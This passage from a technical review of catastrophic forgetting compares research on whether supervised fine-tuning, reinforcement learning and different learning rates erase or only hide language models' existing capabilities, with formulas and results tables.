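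The model kept its ability to count *a* because it could already count *b* before fine-tuning. When *b* made up 10% of the counting questions, a model with 50,000 steps of pretraining counted *b* with 15.8% accuracy, and one with 200,000 steps reached 99.9%. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same data, without the shortcut, at the lowest learning rate. Accuracy at counting *a* dropped from 99.9% to 21% in the first model and stayed at 100% in the second.

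### Finding the old count behind the low scores

Pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning all found the old skill in models that scored badly on it. In models whose pretraining included little of *b* and that had learned the shortcut at the small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. Deleting them also lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which suggests that they were the wrapper. In most settings, linear probes could recover the number of *a*s from the activations about as well as before fine-tuning.

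Reverse fine-tuning gave a more mixed result. Models that could count *b* before fine-tuning went back to counting *a* perfectly within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with only the weakly relevant capability needed about 3,000. The control model, which had learned to count *b* but never *a*, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates. A skill that returns in a few hundred steps was very likely there all along. The weakly relevant models needed only about a third fewer steps than the control, which is much weaker evidence that the skill survived, and this is the case where Jain and colleagues report finding wrappers.

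The wrapper also does not match the formula $g(n) = n + 1$ exactly. A model that always added one would never be right about *a*, but after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 on strings that all had the shortcut, the model was right on 17.5% of ordinary strings.

### Where the old skill was damaged

In the same experiments, fine-tuning sometimes did alter the old capability. In the grammar model, probe accuracy for the number of *a*s dropped when the learning rate was medium and the capability was only weakly relevant. A developer who teaches a model something new at an ordinary fine-tuning rate is in this situation. The large rate lowered probe accuracy more, again mostly when the capability was only weakly relevant.

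In the compiled model, fine-tuning without the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.01 changed the attention pattern, but retraining at a very low rate could still restore the old skill. Retraining could not restore it after fine-tuning at 0.1, and Jain and colleagues conclude that a rate this large harms the capability itself.

In a second compiled model, the damage began at much lower learning rates. Its first block sorts the letters in a string, and its third block picks the fifth-largest from the sorted list. The researchers fine-tuned it to pick a letter of a different rank. The sensible change is to keep the sorting and pick from another place in the list, but the model did this only at the lowest rate, 0.0001, where it reached 91.1% accuracy. At 0.001, fine-tuning disrupted the sorting and accuracy was only 28.5%. At 0.1, the model reached 99.3%, but the original sorting was gone.

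The wrapper evidence should look strongest when the fine-tuning data contains the shortcut. A model that answers "how many *b*s?" by counting *a*s and adding one still has to count *a*s, so training rewards it for keeping the old skill. Consistent with this, the probes read the number of *a*s more accurately when more of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. But developers usually worry about losing capabilities that the new task doesn't use.

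Some of the evidence does come from training without the shortcut. Jain and colleagues found that at the smallest learning rate, pruning could restore the old skill whatever share of the strings contained the shortcut, even when none did. But in the model that had rarely seen *b*, training at that rate without the shortcut raised accuracy on *b* only from 27.1% to 51.8%. The old skill may have survived because the model hadn't finished learning the new one, which is little help to anyone who needs both.

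### Tracking objects in a 7-billion-parameter model

Counting letters is unlike most of what people use language models for. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in Llama-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and in three fine-tuned versions of it. They tested entity tracking. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then has to complete "Box F contains the".

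The researchers first identified the parts of Llama-7B that it uses to answer the questions. They did this by running the model on a question, replacing the signal passing between two components with the signal from a scrambled question, and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. This picked out 72 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. They then replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, so that only the 72 could respond to the question, and repeated this in the fine-tuned models with the same 72 heads.

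| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Chat conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The circuit from the base model therefore still accounts for most of the model's performance after fine-tuning, with or without low-rank adapters.

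The heads also kept their roles. In all four models, the circuit locates the right object in the text and passes its position to a last group of heads, which fetch the object. The clearest evidence that fine-tuning improved this mechanism is that when Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match that of the tuned models. This would be unlikely to work if fine-tuning had changed the form in which the heads pass information along.

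The change in the arithmetic-tuned models was not just superficial, though, since fine-tuning more than doubled the size of the circuit. When the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the originals.

Entity tracking held steady in one of the fine-tuned models and improved in the other two. This work therefore shows how a capability grows during fine-tuning, but it can't show whether a capability survives after a model stops displaying it. Prakash and colleagues also caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models.

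### Getting a skill back by changing the prompt

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) examines skills that fine-tuned models appeared to have lost. It proposes that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in its data. If so, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old skill back. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so one of the paper's methods was to translate the prompt into another language, which recovered some of the lost abilities.

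Jain and colleagues cite this work to support their view, and one of their grammar experiments shows the effect under controlled conditions. They gave the model three tokens that all meant "count". In pretraining, the first token appeared in questions about every letter, while the other two appeared only in questions about *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, always with the first token.

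After fine-tuning, the model couldn't count *a* when the question used the first token. With either of the other two tokens, it counted *a* perfectly if it had seen enough of *b* in pretraining. Probes found the number of *a*s in the middle layers even when the model answered wrongly with the first token.

If changing the prompt revives a skill, that is strong evidence that the skill persisted, because there was no retraining that could have taught it again. Failure to revive a skill this way is less informative. In models that had rarely seen *b*, changing the token didn't restore perfect counting, which could mean that the skill was damaged or that the new token wasn't different enough to avoid the learned change.

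### Spurious forgetting

One objection to much of this evidence is that small rates preserve old capabilities only because they let the model change very little. The best test is a long run at a small rate in which the model thoroughly learns something new. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a run, using invented biographies. Each fictional person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. A model first read statements about 100,000 of these people and then learned to answer questions about them. Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. The pretraining rate was 0.001. Fine-tuning started at 0.000005, two hundred times lower, and ran for 62,500 steps.

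Within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on questions about the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. With an Adam-type optimizer, 150 steps at that learning rate can move a weight by only about 0.00075, less than a tenth of the typical weight in the open models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. Such a small change seems unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of 100,000 biographies.

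To find out, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% for the model from step 150 and 96% for the model from the end of training. The scoring was stricter than before because the whole answer had to match, not only its first token. They call this kind of drop *spurious forgetting*, meaning that the model keeps the knowledge but loses task alignment, their term for the ability to apply it to the question.

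By the end of training, the model answered more than 99% of the questions about the new people correctly. So a small learning rate, given enough steps, can teach a model a lot of new material and leave almost all of the old facts recoverable. The 4% that wasn't recovered suggests that the model had also begun to actually lose some old facts.

Zheng and colleagues looked at the weights for an explanation. The first 150 steps changed them in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which fits the idea that those steps mainly undid it. Later steps moved in clearly different directions, especially in the lowest layers. They also offer a simplified proof of how an output can shift without destroying what was there. Take a single linear layer $Y = WX$ and suppose the update satisfies $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. Then

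$$Y^\top (\Delta W\, X) = X^\top W^\top \Delta W\, X = 0,$$

so whatever the update adds to the output is at right angles to everything the layer produced before. The old signal is still present, but the layers above now receive it mixed with something new. Real transformers are not stacks of linear layers, however, and Zheng and colleagues expect only the lowest layers to come close to meeting the condition. Their measurements support it only indirectly, because they compared the directions of successive updates with each other and the proof concerns the update and the weights themselves.

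Keeping the old knowledge usable was harder than showing that it was there. Freezing the lowest layers, including the input embeddings, raised final accuracy on the people in the original data from 11% to 44%. Mixing in old data equal to a fifth of the original set raised it to 77%.

They saw similar drops and recoveries in ordinary language models. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones. In another test, training on ten examples removed the safety behaviour of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and training on ten more restored it almost completely. The second result is weaker evidence that the original behaviour persisted, because the ten repair examples were refusals of harmful requests and could have taught the model to refuse again.

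A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), argues that task alignment usually covers only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, this would help explain why a few training steps can ruin a model's scores and why so little retraining restores them.

### How long a capability persists

The linear-readout definition of a capability is generous, since a model can meet it without being able to use the answer. Some of the evidence meets a stricter standard, which requires the model to output the right answer. The Llama circuits, the models that counted again when the question used another token, and the recovered biographies all meet it, although the biographies needed retraining first.

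*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also tests what a model can do with the knowledge it keeps. It uses an artificial grammar, as Jain and colleagues did. The researchers pretrained transformers on strings from the full grammar, deleted some of the rules, and fine-tuned the models on strings from the remaining rules. The models had nothing new to learn and only had to stop producing certain patterns.

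The models quickly stopped using the deleted rules. But when given a string that already used one, they could still interpret it and predict which symbols might follow. This confirms the wrapper view's central prediction in a different grammar, using a test of whether models can use the information as well as whether they store it. After much longer fine-tuning, the ability to interpret the deleted rules also deteriorated. A capability that survives 10,000 steps may not survive many times that number, so a report that a capability persisted needs to give the length of training as well as the learning rate.

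A capability that persists only internally is as good as lost to someone using the model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with the models they came from and finds that they improve on the new task but get worse at general abilities such as following instructions and understanding other languages. The loss is most obvious when one request needs both kinds of ability. In the MathIF benchmark, the model has to solve a mathematics problem while obeying a constraint such as writing only in lowercase letters, so failing at either spoils the whole response. These comparisons are based on scores, so they don't show whether the underlying abilities persisted.

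## The view that supervised fine-tuning destroys capabilities because of its data

One explanation for the drop in fine-tuned models' general scores is that the training text comes from outside the model. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are usually written by a person or another model, often in words the model being trained would hardly ever have chosen. Researchers call this off-policy training. On-policy training uses answers that the model has just generated, as reinforcement learning (RL) does when it rewards the good ones. On this view, off-policy answers pull a model far from its original behaviour and damage its existing skills, while on-policy training keeps it close to that behaviour.

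### Two ways to be right

Suppose a model is asked a question with two right answers, one in its own style and one in the style of a textbook. It gives the first 45% of the time, the second 5% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. SFT on textbook answers pushes the second towards 100%. RL rewards both right answers, and mostly reinforces the one the model already gives more often. If RL keeps the two in their original proportion, the model ends up giving the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Both methods eliminate the wrong answers, but RL changes the model much less.

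The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers $y$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With the new model as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, the divergence is 0.69 after RL and 3.00 after SFT. (The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.)

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that keeping the right answers in their old proportions is the smallest change, by this measure, that removes all the wrong ones. Let $S$ be the set of right answers and $\pi_0$ the base model. For any distribution $q$ that contains only right answers,

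$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S).$$

The last term depends only on how often the base model was right, and is 0.69 in the example. The first term is zero if $q$ keeps the old proportions and positive otherwise. For the textbook answers, it is 2.30.

They also prove that a simple form of RL, repeated until it converges, reaches the model closest to the original among those the training can represent that do the task perfectly. They acknowledge that the proof needs conditions neural networks don't generally meet. SFT doesn't favor nearby solutions, because it moves the model toward the example answers, however far away they are.

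### Does divergence predict forgetting?

To test this on language models, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tasks that involve choosing software tools. The example answers for SFT came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. For RL, they used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several of the model's answers to the same question, and they rewarded only correct answers. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of instruction following and coding.

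They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With RL, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat as the model improved on the new one. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp fall in old-task scores. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old performance while new-task accuracy was modest, then lost it quickly as that accuracy neared its maximum. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

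Running RL to convergence many times on a language model takes too much compute, so the researchers looked for the cause of forgetting in a small image classifier. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different solutions were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

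Across hundreds of runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the KL divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on the *new* task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in internal activations accounted for a little over half. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71%. If this holds widely, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing the model on old tasks.

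The theorem doesn't quite match this measurement, because it is about $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which averages over the new model's answers, whereas the best predictor averages over the base model's. The difference hardly mattered in the classifier, where the theorem's version accounted for 93%.

In their most informative run, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated, for every digit, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the base model's predictions, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained classifier matched RL. At least in this classifier, then, imitation itself does no special harm, and the amount of forgetting depends on which of the possible correct answers the model learns to imitate.

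RL also differs from SFT in pushing the model away from wrong answers, which could explain the result. An experiment on the chemistry task compared four methods, with and without on-policy data and with and without this push. On-policy data made the difference, since a method that trained only on the model's own right answers behaved much like GRPO, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT.

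### Fresh answers and stale ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The answers for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They then tested the models on the other tasks, as well as on harder mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The results below, for the two larger models, show the gain on the new task and then the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

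| Model | New task | SFT | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

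GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which might have protected the old skills. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little in most cases.

They also tried SFT on the model's own answers. They sampled five answers per question from the model before training, kept the correct ones and trained on those. Llama-3.2-1B still lost 34.6 points after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's. Training on the model's own answers caused the larger drop in three of the six comparisons they list for the two smallest models.

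This result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the view. According to the proof in *RL's Razor*, no perfectly accurate target is closer to the base model than right answers sampled from that model. But the Llama model trained on such answers ended up about ten times as far from its base as the RL model did, by Chen and colleagues' estimate of the divergence. Presumably it learned the particular sampled answers too closely, or its training steps were too large for it to settle near the distribution those answers came from.

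When two Qwen models were trained on new answers they generated at the start of each pass through the data, they matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. The answers seem to need updating as the model changes, although once per pass was often enough.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Llama-3.2-1B forgot slightly less after SFT on Countdown than after SFT on MMLU, although its divergence on the new task was about 26 times as large for Countdown. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

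They start their explanation of why RL forgets less than SFT by noting that the textbook expectation is the opposite. SFT minimises the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over the example answers, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. RL in effect minimises the reverse divergence, averaged over the trained model's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes this choice of which distribution to sample from as the key difference. SFT is expected to preserve more because it tries to cover every kind of answer in the target, while RL concentrates on a few.

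In a simulation with a single bell curve as the model, SFT lost less of the old behaviour than RL, as expected. By the time the model had learned the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and RL had lost 0.70. The result reversed when the model had two bell curves, one for the old behaviour and one that could move to the new task. SFT took probability away from the old curve to cover the new target and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while RL moved the second curve and barely changed the first. A language model is presumably more like the second case, since it can already behave in many ways.

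The simulation is less decisive than it looks, because the SFT run that forgot used a learning rate fifteen times that of the RL run. SFT failed to reach the new target at RL's learning rate, and Chen and colleagues tested no rates in between. RL also began to forget when the new target was far from anything the model already did.

### Turning example answers into on-policy training

RL needs a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) designed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. It relies on a model's ability to do better with an example in its prompt. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question $x$ and an example answer $c$, while the student sees only the question. Training then repeats four steps.

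1. The student writes its own answer $y$ to the question.
2. At each token of that answer, the software computes the student's probabilities for the next token, and the teacher's probabilities given the same text so far.
3. It changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. It moves the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's.

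The objective is the divergence between the two,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right].$$

The second expression averages over answers $y$ that the student wrote, which makes the method on-policy. If the student already answers as the teacher would, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and there is nothing to learn. In practice, reversing the divergence at each token, while still using the student's own answers as the text, gave better results.

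The slow-moving teacher in step 4 is a compromise. Training was stable with a fixed teacher, but the student learned less because the teacher didn't reflect what the student had learned. Training diverged when the teacher was identical to the current student.

The teacher also has to answer correctly and stay close to the base model. On the tool-choice task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with one in its prompt. With the example, it diverged from the base model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT on the same examples. The teacher used the examples to solve the problems without copying their wording.

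The main results all come from that model. Each gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before (new task only) | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool choice | 42.9 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more and lost about one point at most to forgetting. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it retained the earlier tasks under SDFT, but under SFT it lost each task soon after training moved on to the next.

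Another experiment shows how the content of the examples can damage a model. Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers, but the medical examples contained no such reasoning. SFT on them shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on the medical questions themselves fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its responses stayed nearly as long and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

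SDFT takes about four times as long to train as SFT and depends on the model learning well from examples in its prompt. In chemistry, it scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. It also worked poorly for teaching step-by-step reasoning to models that didn't already do it. Staying close to the base model is a disadvantage when the aim is a large change in behaviour.

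### Damage in ordinary fine-tuned models

Other work shows large losses without comparing on-policy and off-policy training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that general capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 19 pairs of models before and after SFT. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models are popular downloads for mathematics or coding, and they had learned a great deal. The mathematics models improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on a set of competition problems. One 14-billion-parameter coding model lost 73.4 points in conversational question answering.

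The average gives equal weight to eleven measures, two of which come from just three models trained to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals. These models almost always failed to reply in the language of the question, and they usually gave nutritional values even when the input was unrelated to food. Their scores fell by more than 75 points on both measures. Without these two measures, the average fall is about 24 points, which is still large, though some of it may reflect only a change in the form of the answers.

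Even a small dataset can cause losses of this kind. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) on Qwen 2.5 models with 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20.9 points for the one with 14 billion. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest model had scored before fine-tuning.

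They then kept the same examples and changed the training in two ways. The first was a penalty on divergence from the base model, which turns the loss into

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second was replay, which mixes in text like that used in pretraining. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so Riemer and colleagues used an open collection of web text instead.

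Averaged over the four model sizes, forgetting was 15.4 points without replay or a penalty. Adding one replay example for every new example reduced it to 5.4 points, with almost no effect on learning. A penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ reduced it to 1.2 points, but also cut the gain on the new tasks by more than a quarter. Replay with a penalty a tenth as strong reduced forgetting to 2.8 points, and the models learned the new tasks as well as they did with neither.

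The new-task answers were off-policy in all these runs, so off-policy answers don't have to cause heavy forgetting. The penalty's success does support the part of the view that blames divergence from the base model. The penalty may have made little difference in Chen and colleagues' RL experiments because training on the model's own answers already kept it close to the base model.

### The learning rates behind the results

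None of these studies was designed to find the learning rate at which SFT causes the least forgetting, and their methods for choosing a rate were quite different.

| Study | Learning rate for SFT | How it was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor* (language models) | Five values from 0.00001 to 0.00009 | Best trade-offs among all runs |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.0001 for models of 1–1.5 billion parameters, 0.000005 for 7–8 billion | No reason given |
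| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | 0.000005, 0.00001 or 0.00005 | Best validation score on the new task |
| *SFT-as-Context* | Varies by model | For 16 of the 19 models, by their original developers |
| Riemer and colleagues | 0.0001, with LoRA | Early runs on the 3-billion model, then used for every size |

*RL's Razor* has the fairest procedure, because a run with slightly lower accuracy and much less forgetting could still count in SFT's favour. But it tested no language model at a learning rate below 0.00001. The SDFT comparison included a lower rate but selected each model only by its score on the new task, so it would choose a high rate that gained half a point there even if it lost ten points elsewhere. Riemer and colleagues used a single rate, which may also help explain why their larger models forgot more, since larger models often need lower rates.

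Chen and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001 for SFT on a model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. They used the higher rate for their smaller models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Their largest loss is harder to attribute to the learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 38.5 points at a stated rate of 0.000005, which is already low by current standards. They list the same rate for the RL run that lost nothing. With one answer per question, the SFT run would have taken fewer than 200 steps. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse after 150 steps at that rate, in a model that they later found had kept the knowledge. Joshi and colleagues chose the Llama-3.1-8B case for one of their reruns and found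 SFT settings that avoided the loss.

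## The view that most forgetting comes from too large a learning rate

Joshi and colleagues reran the Llama-3.1-8B experiment with the same off-policy example answers, changing only the learning rate and the batch size. The model learned more than it had with the original settings and lost no performance on its earlier tasks.

The rerun also explains why Chen and colleagues saw so much damage at a stated learning rate of only 0.000005. Their released training script uses 0.00005, ten times the stated rate, and Joshi and colleagues saw similarly heavy forgetting at that rate.

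They reran four of the original comparisons. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on five other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT, original setting | SFT, gentler setting | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
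| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The original settings use a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller. The gentler settings use learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00002 and batch sizes of 16 or 32. All the SFT runs, original and gentler, trained on off-policy answers, so those answers can't be the cause of most of the loss. They may cause some of it, because the smaller model still lost about three points less with RL than with gentle SFT.

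### Medical calculations at a fifth of the learning rate

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued for smaller learning rates. They noticed that many reports of severe forgetting came from runs at 0.000005 or 0.00002, so they compared those rates with 0.000001.

Their main dataset, MedCalc, has about 10,000 training examples. In each, the model must work out a clinical score or measurement from a short patient note, with worked reasoning provided for it to imitate. In a second dataset, ESCI, the task is to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. They chose these tasks because open models do badly on them, and developers have the most reason to fine-tune models on tasks they do badly.

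They trained for 20 passes through the data with a batch size of 16 and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the new task. The general score is the average across tests of instruction following, school mathematics and coding, excluding any test on which the original model scored below 50%. The MedCalc results below list accuracy on the new task, then the general score, both in percent.

| Learning rate | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | Average |
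|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.8 / 78.4 | 55.9 / 67.3 | 53.4 / 69.2 |
| 0.000005 | 54.6 / 33.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 | 55.8 / 38.1 |

On average, models trained at the higher rate scored 2.4 points higher on medical calculations and 31 points lower on general ability than those trained at the lower rate. Gemma did worse on both at the higher rate. Only Qwen2.5-3B lost much medical accuracy at the lower rate, five points, but its general ability was nearly 29 points higher.

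The best rate depended on the task. When Lin and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter coding model mathematics from 395,000 examples, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best trade-off, and a rate of 0.0000005 held back learning. On the shopping task, a model trained to give only the label, without reasoning, did about as well at 0.000005 as at 0.000001.

### The theoretical argument

To explain these results, Lin and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. A text that the model finds likely takes few bits to encode and a surprising one takes many, so forgetting shows up as an increase in the code length of old data. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the old data and $P_2$ that of the new. If fine-tuning turns the model $q$ into $q'$, the change in code length on the old data is

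$$\Delta L(P_1) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, q') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, q).$$

They approximate each training step as a partial move from the model's current probabilities towards those in the new data:

$$q_{\text{new}}(a) \propto q(a)^{1-\lambda}\, p(a)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $a$ is a possible next token, $p$ is the target distribution and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the step, which is smaller when the learning rate is lower. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the target is 0.1. A step of $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers that token's probability to 0.5, and a step of $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers it to about 0.85.

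Now fix the improvement on the new data at $\Delta_\star$ and let training take as many steps as it needs. Under their assumptions,

$$\Delta L(P_1) \le k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2 \lambda,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Halving the step size halves the second term. The first term stays, however small the steps, so the bound never promises that a model can learn for free.

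Another result relates the safe step size to the number of hard tokens, which are tokens the model finds very unlikely. The largest step that keeps forgetting within a given limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens halve the safe step. This would explain the shopping result, since a bare label contains fewer hard tokens than a label with reasoning.

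The theorem gives an upper bound on forgetting, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that a model forgets less. It also describes an idealised update, which Lin and colleagues say is not equivalent to SFT. Testing the idea in real training requires comparing models that have reached the same training loss.

### Giving less weight to surprising tokens

The constants in the bound depend mainly on how far training pushes the few hard tokens. In the MedCalc answers, the models already gave the median token a probability near 1. One of the hard tokens was the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", a clinical fact that pretraining text rarely contains.

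Lin and colleagues therefore designed token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by a weight. They choose the weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. The first sum favours tokens with a low loss, and the second keeps the weight from piling up on just a few. The solution is proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01, which is also the minimum they allow.

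The software recomputes the weights at every step, so a hard token counts for more as the model learns it. It also resets $\tau$ for each batch to the median of the examples' average losses. With $\tau$ fixed at 1 and a learning rate of 0.000005, Qwen3-4B scored 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ was reset for each batch.

At that rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered medical accuracy from 55.8% to 54.2%. Lowering the rate was simpler and worked far better. Plain SFT at 0.000001 had a general score of 69.2%, with medical accuracy only 0.8 points below TALR's at the higher rate. Adding TALR at the lower rate raised the general score by 2.4 points and lowered medical accuracy by 3.3 points.

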